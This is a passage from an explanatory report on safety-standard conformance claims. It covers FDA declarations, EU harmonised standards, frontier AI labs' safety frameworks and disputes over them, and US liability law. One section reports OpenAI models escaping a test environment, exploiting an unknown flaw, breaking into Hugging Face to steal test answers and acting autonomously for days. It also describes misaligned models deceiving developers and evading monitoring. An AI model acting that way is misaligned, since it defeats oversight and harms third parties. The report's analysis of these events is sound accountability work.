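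Others make mistakes, and the FDA reports that applicants sometimes use an edition it does not recognise, overlook that it has recognised only part of a standard, or apply a standard to the wrong type of device. Paperwork may also have put some companies off. An FDA (2007) form had a table in which applicants recorded, section by section, how they conformed and where they deviated. A completed table is close to an ideal checkable claim, but it takes work to fill in. The form also seems to have been unpopular, judging by the title of an article in the trade publication The Gray Sheet, *Maligned 510(k) Standards Submission Form Will Get A Facelift*.

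The FDA would like manufacturers to use declarations of conformity more often. Colburn asked the workshop how the agency could encourage this and what obstacles stood in the way. The agency probably would not have asked if nearly every company that could sign a declaration already did.

None of these accounts gives fear of prosecution as a reason. I think this is weak evidence that companies don't fear it, because most of the accounts come from the FDA, and a company is unlikely to tell its regulator that it worries about having made a false statement.

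### Accredited test laboratories

A declaration is more useful to a reviewer who trusts the laboratory that did the tests, so the FDA runs the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA). The scheme began as a pilot, and Congress made it permanent in 2022.

The FDA approves accreditation bodies, which check laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and the FDA's own specifications. Each laboratory then applies to the FDA to join the scheme. A device maker that uses a laboratory in the scheme sends the FDA a declaration of conformity and the laboratory's summary report, and the FDA does not intend to ask further questions about the test methods.

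The scheme covers tests of electrical safety and of whether a device's materials harm the body. The FDA chose the standards for these tests partly because reviewers often asked for more information when device makers used them. The scheme would not have helped Ostrell with its software process, but it might have made the electrical declaration easier for a reviewer to accept.

Use of the scheme has grown from a very low start. Only five applications included its tests in 2022, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Releases ASCA Annual Report for 2022*. Figures in the FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* imply 46 applications in 2023, 82 in 2024 and 136 in 2025. In 2025, 123 of the applications were 510(k)s, or about 3% of the 510(k)s the FDA receives in a year.

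The FDA asked for a complete test report only once in those 136 applications, and seven applications had deficiencies. That is encouraging, given how often these standards used to prompt questions. But the FDA's report has no comparable figures for applications outside the scheme, and the companies that join may be more careful than average.

By December 2025, the FDA had accredited 102 laboratories and audited four. It removed two of those four from the scheme after their audits, and the other two audits were still open. The FDA may have audited the laboratories it was most worried about, so the rest may not fail at the same rate. Still, the removals suggest that laboratories need continued checks after they are accredited.

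The FDA and the industry seem to think the scheme is worth keeping, since their draft agreement on user fees for 2028–2032 would reinvest in it.

### The presumption of conformity in Europe

Under Article 8 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a device that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies have adopted at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard is optional, as the FDA notes in its guidance on recognising standards.

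The presumption of conformity is useful because the regulation states its requirements in general terms. A company that meets the harmonised standard can point to it instead of having to argue that its own solution is safe enough. An authority that disagrees then needs a reason not to accept the standard as sufficient.

The benefit is limited because a harmonised standard usually covers only some of the legal requirements, and the company has to show by other means that it meets the rest. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, compares this with the FDA's system, in which conformity to a standard may not be enough for approval.

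In Europe, though, "declaration of conformity" means something different. EU law requires the maker of almost any medical device to sign one declaring that the device meets the regulation. A signed EU declaration therefore doesn't show that a company was willing to make a voluntary claim about a standard.

### Products that need no approval

Legal risk doesn't always stop companies from making formal claims. Every application in the FDA's laboratory scheme should include a declaration of conformity, so medical device makers probably signed well over a hundred in 2025 in that scheme alone, even though making a false one would have been a prohibited act.

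But these companies already had to collect evidence and submit it to an FDA reviewer, and the declaration let them send less of it. A US carmaker certifies its own vehicles to the federal safety standards without waiting for a regulator's approval, so declaring conformity to ISO 26262 wouldn't replace any paperwork. It would only add work and give people a statement to hold against the company later.

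A device maker's claim also goes first to an FDA reviewer, who knows the standard, can ask for the data, and understands why a good device might miss a clause. A carmaker that published a list of its deviations from a standard would also have to explain them to customers and journalists, who are less able to interpret them and might reasonably wonder why the list existed at all.

If Congress required approval for self-driving vehicles and let companies support their applications with declarations of conformity, as the FDA does, the declarations would work best for parts with clear physical tests, such as brakes. They would save companies much less paperwork on ISO 26262 and UL 4600, which rely heavily on process and argument, as ISO 14971 does. A regulator that followed the FDA's approach would probably still ask to see much of the safety case, so companies would have less reason to declare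 conformity to the standards that matter most to the driving software.

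## What do frontier AI developers claim about their own safety frameworks?

Frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them. By contrast, a device maker that signs a declaration of conformity claims to meet a standard someone else wrote, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published promises about how they will handle dangerous capabilities, but a promise about future conduct is not a claim of conformance. When critics alleged in 2025 and 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had broken particular promises, none of the three admitted a breach, and each replied, in effect, that its framework did not require what the critics thought it did.

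### Firm promises and who interprets them

Some of the promises are firm. In the version of its framework that METR compared with others in December 2025, Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". This wording gives Meta no discretion once those conditions are met, but Meta itself assesses the model and decides whether mitigation has failed.

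OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when development can resume.

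OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. This exception is easier to check than most of the framework because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the exception, much as a careful company lists its deviations from a standard.

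OpenAI also keeps discretion in less visible ways. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and makes the final decision, which the board of directors can reverse. OpenAI will work with outside testers "if we deem" that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. It promises to investigate reported violations of the framework and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it doesn't promise to publish what it finds, so outsiders might never learn of a violation that OpenAI had found and corrected.

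*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called the framework's structure more sensible than the previous version's. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

The table gives one commitment from each developer. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI developers' safety policies.

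| Developer and date | Commitment | What the developer decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Safeguards "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels" | Which level of risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "halt further development" at Critical | Whether a model is Critical, and which safeguards would be enough |
| Google DeepMind, February 2026 | New evaluations after "a material increase in performance" | Which increases are material |
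| Meta, December 2025 | "we will stop development" | Whether it can mitigate the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Which models the rule covers |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

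### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would apply a particular safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability. In December 2025, METR still counted version 2.2 among the frameworks with conditions for halting development. Gallagher reports that in version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the core commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

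Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, had helped design the original policy and said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

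Kaplan's reason is competitive disadvantage, which would apply to almost any safety promise that rivals do not share. Karnofsky's is more interesting because it suggests that a firm promise can make a developer's test results less trustworthy. If so, a looser promise might lead to more honest testing. But a carmaker's engineers are also under pressure to find that a brake passes, and the usual remedy is to have someone else test it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. This would have addressed Karnofsky's concern but made Kaplan's worse.

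Gallagher notes that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic at least made the change openly, in a numbered version of its policy. It can now conform to that policy without ever pausing, though it did not break its promise to pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute describes these statements as supporting a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms each could verify. Because the pause depends on joint action, no single developer could break such a promise. The companies did not specify what would trigger a pause.

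### A separate document for regulators

Just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations.

OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The new framework defines its highest tier of cyber risk in almost the same way as the Preparedness Framework defines its Critical threshold, but it omits the promise to halt development. Instead, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds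 safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

Both developers therefore put their most specific promises in one document and gave regulators another. The most likely explanation is that they choose words more cautiously when a regulator can enforce them. A more innocent explanation, which OpenAI gives for keeping two documents, is that a legal document has to follow the categories in the law, while a company's own policy can include categories the law doesn't yet have. But that doesn't explain why the promise to halt appears in only one of them.

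In its document for regulators, OpenAI makes firmer commitments about revising its framework. It promises to publish material changes, with its justification for them, within 30 days, and to assess the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not adhered to the European code of practice, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct this. It does not promise to publish the results of the assessment, so the yearly review need not produce a public claim of conformance.

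### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, which OpenAI published on 5 February 2026, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but took the precaution because it could not rule out that the model had. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, including one in which it completed 80% of simulated attacks on a network, up from 53% for its predecessor.

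OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists several safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability. One is protection against misalignment during "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use inside OpenAI. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment protections and therefore broke both its own framework and the California law.

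OpenAI replied that the protections were not required. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the protections only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" and reports the spokesperson's claim that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. This is a rare statement of compliance from a frontier developer, but it concerns the law and doesn't address each commitment in the framework.

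The disputed passage is in a table. One column describes the risk from a model with High cyber capability, and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI requires. In the safeguards column, OpenAI asks for protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" a long-range autonomy capability appears only in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both capabilities might get around sandboxes and monitoring, and so weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk.

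The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is possible. If the safeguard exists only to deal with that risk, and only autonomous models pose it, then a model without autonomy doesn't need the safeguard. But OpenAI attached one condition to the requirement, large-scale internal deployment, and could easily have added autonomy as another. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as OpenAI's potential response to any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any area. If the cyber requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that. The April 2025 critique had already identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards, ten months before there was a model in dispute.

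Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

OpenAI could also have accepted the requirement and argued that it had met it, but it came close to admitting that it had not, if the requirement applied. An appendix to the framework lists arguments that would show a misaligned model to be safe enough. The first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for this and had relied on substitutes. It had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and it said that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment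 risks".

The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges that the security company Irregular gave it in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not seen good evidence of that capability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

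The Midas Project also argued, fairly, that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous passage, resolved the ambiguity in its own favour and announced the result in the model's safety report. A standards committee can also write an ambiguous sentence, but a company that wants to claim conformance to the standard doesn't get to decide what the committee meant. The California Attorney General's office, which could bring a case under the state law, would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

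### Disputes at Google and xAI

A numerical threshold does not settle such disputes if the developer can decide which models it applies to. xAI's 50% limit on lying is one of the clearest rules in any framework. One week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

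Google's dispute with the Midas Project was about what counts as a new model. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, since Google had promised in its safety framework to run evaluations after a material increase in performance. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had shown the launch to be safe.

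Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. If Google ran the further tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, and the complaint would be about what it told the public.

Most of the evidence in these two cases comes from the Midas Project, which exists to find such failures and probably says less about the promises developers keep. But the xAI case does not depend much on trusting the Midas Project, because the rule and the score are both numbers.

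### When OpenAI reached its highest threshold

The argument about OpenAI's wording returned in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several safety experts said the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

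Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had met OpenAI's Critical standard, but he conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough to qualify. That doubt affects only the first way of meeting the standard. Under the second, OpenAI could have argued that Hugging Face was not a hardened target or that the strategy was not new, since it defines neither term, but it did not. When Nolan asked whether the models met the standard, OpenAI said that it was reviewing the incident and would publish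 a technical report.

Johnston also went back to the February dispute and asked "where are the safeguards now". The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition for misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI began to act on the threshold in August. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents the evidence about Astra as separate from the Hugging Face incident. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The new monitoring needed about 20% more computing power for the work it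 covered, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

This is good evidence that a framework can affect what a developer does. OpenAI applied its own highest label to a model it wanted to release, and it accepted delay and expense. It is harder to say whether OpenAI fully kept its promise to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. It slowed one model and paused one large training run, which may or may not amount to that. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In mid-August, when it already had preliminary evidence about Astra, it was still preparing the new version. OpenAI broke no promise by being late, because it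 had only stated an expectation.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Several AI developers hold a certificate from an outside body for ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard like ISO 9001 but for AI. Within the scope stated on the certificate, the auditor examines matters such as who is responsible for AI risks, how the company assesses them and how it corrects problems.

The certificate is a claim of conformance to rules the developer did not write. But it doesn't show that a particular model is safe, and the standard doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release. A developer could hold the certificate and still break a promise in its own framework. An auditor might ask whether the company has a procedure for choosing safeguards, but would not normally decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed protection against misalignment.

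OpenAI's wording about standards varies by subject, as Aurora's does. In its Frontier Governance Framework, a document about severe risks from AI, OpenAI writes that its approach to AI risk is "informed by" ISO 42001 and other standards, which is an alignment claim. It makes a firmer claim about information security, listing "ISO 27001 certification" among its assurances. The phrase "informed by" does not rule out that OpenAI also holds an ISO 42001 certificate.

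### Outside assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outsiders much closer access than a certification auditor usually gets. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

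In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements address a weakness in the disputes described above, in which critics had to work from published documents. An assessor inside OpenAI in February might have been able to see which misalignment safeguards were in place. But access and a right to publish aren't enough to establish conformance. An assessor would also have to go through the framework one commitment at a time, decide what each requires, and say whether the company has met it. Where the wording is disputed, someone would need the authority to choose between the company's reading and the critics'. Reporting that a model poses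 a low risk is different from judging whether the company met its commitments, though perhaps more useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have different kinds of control over what the public will read. Even a narrow redaction by Anthropic could remove the detail that shows a breach, and a delay by OpenAI could postpone a finding until after the model it concerns is released. Neither power is unreasonable, since a safety report may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack.

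### What grades can show

The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. For its summer 2026 assessment, it collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, including safety frameworks, and the institute averaged their scores.

| Developer | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
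| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D |

The grades are useful for comparing what the developers have written. The experts considered how each framework identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for decisions. They found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The institute credits Anthropic for committing to third-party audits, but urges it to restore its weakened commitment to pausing. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

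The grades rate each developer's framework, not whether the developer follows it, so a company that often ignores a demanding framework could score higher than one that perfectly follows a vague one. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot reconstruct how a company got its mark. The panel is not wholly separate from the companies' critics, because one of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. That connection is not a reason to dismiss an average of seven scores.

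The experts learned from public documents that Anthropic had dropped a promise and that OpenAI had called its own wording ambiguous. But judging conformance also requires knowing which safeguards OpenAI's staff used when they ran GPT-5.3-Codex inside the company, and the experts couldn't learn that from the documents.

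## Does a conformance claim raise or lower legal risk?

In the United States, conforming to a safety standard usually lowers a company's legal risk. Publishing a claim of conformance probably raises it, slightly if the claim is true and greatly if it is false. A company can be liable for a dangerous product even if it never mentioned a standard, and for a false statement about a standard even if nobody was hurt. Silence only reduces the risk of liability for a false statement, though people who discuss why companies stay quiet often merge the two risks.

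A company that stays silent about its conformance can also hide less in court than elsewhere. Someone who sues it can usually demand internal records, including those that show whether it met a standard, whereas the experts who graded AI developers had to work from public documents.

### Standards as evidence after an injury

An injured person who sues a manufacturer will usually allege negligence, a defective design, or both. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. A design-defect claim concerns the product itself, and in many states it falls under strict liability, so even a careful company can lose. Many courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its dangers against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative, which lawyers call the risk-benefit or risk-utility test.

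Marchant's 2025 review of the case law found that in most states both sides in a lawsuit can use voluntary standards as evidence. A manufacturer can offer its conformance as evidence that it acted reasonably, although this is seldom a complete defence. A plaintiff can use non-conformance as evidence of carelessness or of a defect, but this doesn't settle the case on its own.

Plaintiffs can use a voluntary standard against a company that never claimed to follow it. In one of Marchant's examples, a plaintiff who had an accident on a cruise ship's walkway relied on private standards and industry guidelines, and the federal court allowed this even though the guidelines were only advisory. In another, a flight of stairs did not comply with a standard from ASTM, a US standards publisher. The court accepted that the standard wasn't binding and that a jury might find it unpersuasive, but held that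 the noncompliance was enough evidence of a defect to meet the plaintiff's burden at that stage. As Marchant describes the cases, neither argument depended on anything the defendant had said about the standards.

Courts give more weight to a standard from a recognised body such as ISO or SAE than to rules that a few companies wrote for themselves. They give less weight to a standard that the industry has not widely accepted, and they may exclude one that doesn't address the danger that caused the injury. That exclusion could matter a lot for self-driving cars, because proof that the electronics met ISO 26262 would be little help after a crash in which every component worked and the software misjudged a cyclist.

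### Toyota's optional stability control

In April 2010, William Jae Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra on a wet mountain road and went down a cliff, and his injuries left him quadriplegic. Kim and his wife argued that the truck was defective because stability control, which brakes individual wheels to counter a skid, was only an option. One of their experts estimated that adding it would have cost Toyota $300 to $350 per truck. The jury also heard that no manufacturer made stability control standard on pickups at the time. It found for Toyota, and the Kims appealed, arguing that the jury should not have heard about other manufacturers' practices.

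In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, Kruger (2018) held for the California Supreme Court that whether evidence of industry custom is admissible in a strict-liability case depends on its purpose. A company may not use custom to argue that it acted reasonably and so isn't liable, because a whole industry can sell an unsafe product. But a jury may consider custom when it weighs a design's risks and benefits, since other manufacturers' choices may reflect their own research into safety and cost. Kruger treated the industry's technical standards in much the same way.

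Marchant summarises the case as allowing evidence of industry custom to show that the manufacturer acted reasonably. The opinion rules out that use, so such evidence protects manufacturers in California less than the summary suggests.

In a concurring opinion, Justice Dato compared such evidence to telling jurors that a product had won the Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval without explaining the criteria. Similarly, jurors who hear that a car met ISO 26262 learn little about whether it was safe unless someone explains what the standard requires and how that relates to the crash.

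### Pennsylvania's one-way rule

Pennsylvania is stricter about admitting evidence of conformance. According to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court affirms ban on industry and government standards evidence* (2024), a carpenter named Sullivan fell through a scaffold and sued its maker, Werner. Werner wanted to show that the scaffold complied with industry standards and federal workplace safety rules, but the trial court excluded the evidence. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld that decision in December 2023. According to the lead opinion, conformance concerns the manufacturer's conduct, while strict liability concerns the product.

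Only three justices joined that opinion. A fourth agreed with the result mainly because Werner had not built a record showing that the standards were relevant, so the opinion's reasoning may not last. Chief Justice Todd (2023), dissenting in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, counted 46 states that admit evidence of conformance to voluntary standards and only one, Montana, that shares Pennsylvania's ban. The count came from a brief supporting the manufacturer. Sullivan's lawyers acknowledged only 14 other states whose highest courts allow such evidence in some circumstances. Kruger, who had no stake in the case, also wrote that most states admit evidence of industry custom.

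Todd's main complaint was that a plaintiff in Pennsylvania may still show that a product failed to meet a standard. The manufacturer can respond with evidence of conformance if the plaintiff raises the subject, and can use that evidence freely against a negligence claim. Otherwise, it can't use conformance in its defense. This is unfair to a manufacturer that conforms, but it doesn't reduce the legal risk of not conforming.

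The distinction between product and conduct could also weaken ISO 26262 and UL 4600 as evidence in other states, because both standards deal largely with process. A thorough hazard analysis is good evidence that the company took care, but weaker evidence that the finished brake was safe. Neither Kim nor Sullivan involved a process standard, so this is an inference from the courts' reasoning. If it is right, the standards to which self-driving companies avoid claiming conformance would protect them better in negligence suits than in strict liability suits.

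Failing to meet a voluntary standard is still less serious than breaking a law. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted by the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, treats a product as defective if it violates an applicable safety regulation and the violation concerns the risk the regulation was meant to reduce. Failing to meet a requirement of ISO 26262, a voluntary standard, is only evidence of a defect.

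### Conformance and punitive damages

Punitive damages punish reckless or malicious conduct and come on top of compensation. Marchant considers them the most devastating outcome for a maker of self-driving vehicles, partly because several juries may award them in turn. Jurors tend to fear exotic technology and can be especially harsh when a product that its maker promoted as safer hurts someone.

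Conformance is most useful against punitive damages, since it is hard to portray a company as reckless if it followed the industry's accepted safety practice. Georgia courts generally treat punitive damages as improper when the defendant followed the relevant regulations and industry standards. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit has said that proof of compliance tends to negate "conscious disregard". Non-conformance is less certain to help plaintiffs, and Marchant says only that it may "arguably" justify punitive damages.

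The protection has exceptions. Courts have allowed punitive damages against companies that met industry standards but resisted a safer design purely to save money, or that knew of a remaining danger and did not fix it or warn anyone. Suppose the assessor who reviewed the two deviations in Norvane's brake controller had noted that one might make the brakes fail in extreme cold. If Norvane ignored the note, its conformance with the rest of ISO 26262 would be a weak defense against a claim by someone whose van failed to stop in such cold.

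### When the claim itself is false

Several US laws penalise false statements about products, and they differ in who can sue and whether an honest mistake is enough.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must show | Is an honest mistake enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Someone who relied on the statement | A false statement of an important fact, reasonable reliance and a loss | No; the company must have known or been reckless |
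| Misrepresentation by a product's seller, in states that follow the Second Restatement of Torts | A consumer who relied on a public statement and suffered physical harm | A false statement of an important fact about the product | Yes |
| Express warranty | Usually a buyer | A false statement of fact about the goods that formed part of the bargain | Yes |
| Deceptive-practice law | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in many states, consumers | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Usually |
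| Securities fraud | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | An important false statement connected with buying or selling securities; investors must also show reliance and a loss | Generally no |
| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf | A false claim for government money, on a point that matters to payment | No; but reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowledge |

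Medical device makers face a further risk, since falsifying a declaration of conformity to the FDA is an offence in itself.

Suppose Norvane declares that the B2 conforms to ISO 26262:2018, not knowing that an engineer skipped a required test. A fraud case would probably fail because nobody lied. A van maker that bought the B2 because of the declaration could still sue for breach of warranty, but it would have to show that the missing test caused it a loss. If Norvane's managers had known about the skipped test and published the declaration anyway, the company could be liable under nearly every law in the table.

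Norvane's statement that "safety comes first in everything we build" carries almost none of this risk. Under warranty law, a seller's mere opinion or praise does not create a warranty. Courts in fraud and securities cases often dismiss complaints about "puffery", meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

"Our engineering process draws on ISO 26262" is more than puffery, because it would be false if the engineers had never opened the standard. But a plaintiff would have trouble disproving it, and more trouble showing that it caused a loss. Loose wording can still create legal risk. If Norvane printed the sentence beside a picture of the B2 under the heading "Built to the world's toughest standard", a regulator could argue that ordinary customers would take it to mean that the B2 meets ISO 26262.

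A promise in a frontier safety framework is harder to attack as a false statement than a claim about past conduct, because it concerns the future. A developer that breaks such a promise hasn't necessarily misled anyone unless it never meant to keep it, though the breach may be punishable under other laws. If the developer says it *has* followed its framework, records can contradict that claim. OpenAI's statement that it was "confident in our compliance" with safety laws falls between a promise and a claim about past conduct, since confidence is partly an opinion.

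### What Illumina settled

In July 2025, Illumina, which makes genome-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to resolve allegations that included false statements about standards. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company sold federal agencies sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities between February 2016 and September 2023. The government alleged that Illumina "falsely represented" that the software adhered to cybersecurity standards, including ones from ISO and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also alleged that Illumina knowingly neglected security when designing and monitoring the software, and gave the responsible staff too little support.

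Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, started the case as a whistleblower and received $1.9 million of the settlement, which involved no finding of liability. In The Record's *Biotech contractor settles for $9.8 million with DOJ over alleged cybersecurity lapses*, a spokesperson said Illumina denied the allegations and had settled to avoid the uncertainty and expense of a lawsuit.

Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* reports that the government contended the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. Illumina paid $9.8 million, a little over twice the $4.3 million designated as restitution. The False Claims Act allows a court to award three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* argues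 that the absence of a breach should still affect how much the government can recover.

Illumina's settlement shows why a lawyer would worry about the word "adheres". But it doesn't isolate the risk of making such a claim, because the government accused the company of poor security as well as false statements. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the $9.8 million was for the statements. Inside Privacy notes that the government also did not specify which ISO and NIST standards it meant.

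A smaller case from June 2026 shows the mismatch between claimed and actual conformance more clearly. LOGZONE, a contractor for the US Navy, had given itself a perfect score of 110 against a NIST cybersecurity standard, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). That score could be checked, and government assessors then scored the company at -170, on a scale that runs down to -203. The Justice Department announced the settlement in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, again without any finding of liability.

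LOGZONE couldn't have avoided the problem by keeping quiet, because its contracts required it to meet the standard. The same was true of a defence contractor and its buyer, who settled for $8.4 million in May 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2026). It was also true of Honeywell Aerospace, which agreed to pay about $2 million in September 2026, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity*. These cases show that the government pursues false claims about conformance when its own money is involved. They are weaker evidence about a carmaker that sells to the public, because the False Claims Act would not apply to those sales.

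### What a claim might cost Norvane

Some invented numbers show how the risks combine. Suppose Norvane faces a 20% chance of one serious injury lawsuit over the life of the B2. Losing would cost $10 million in compensation, and punitive damages would add $40 million.

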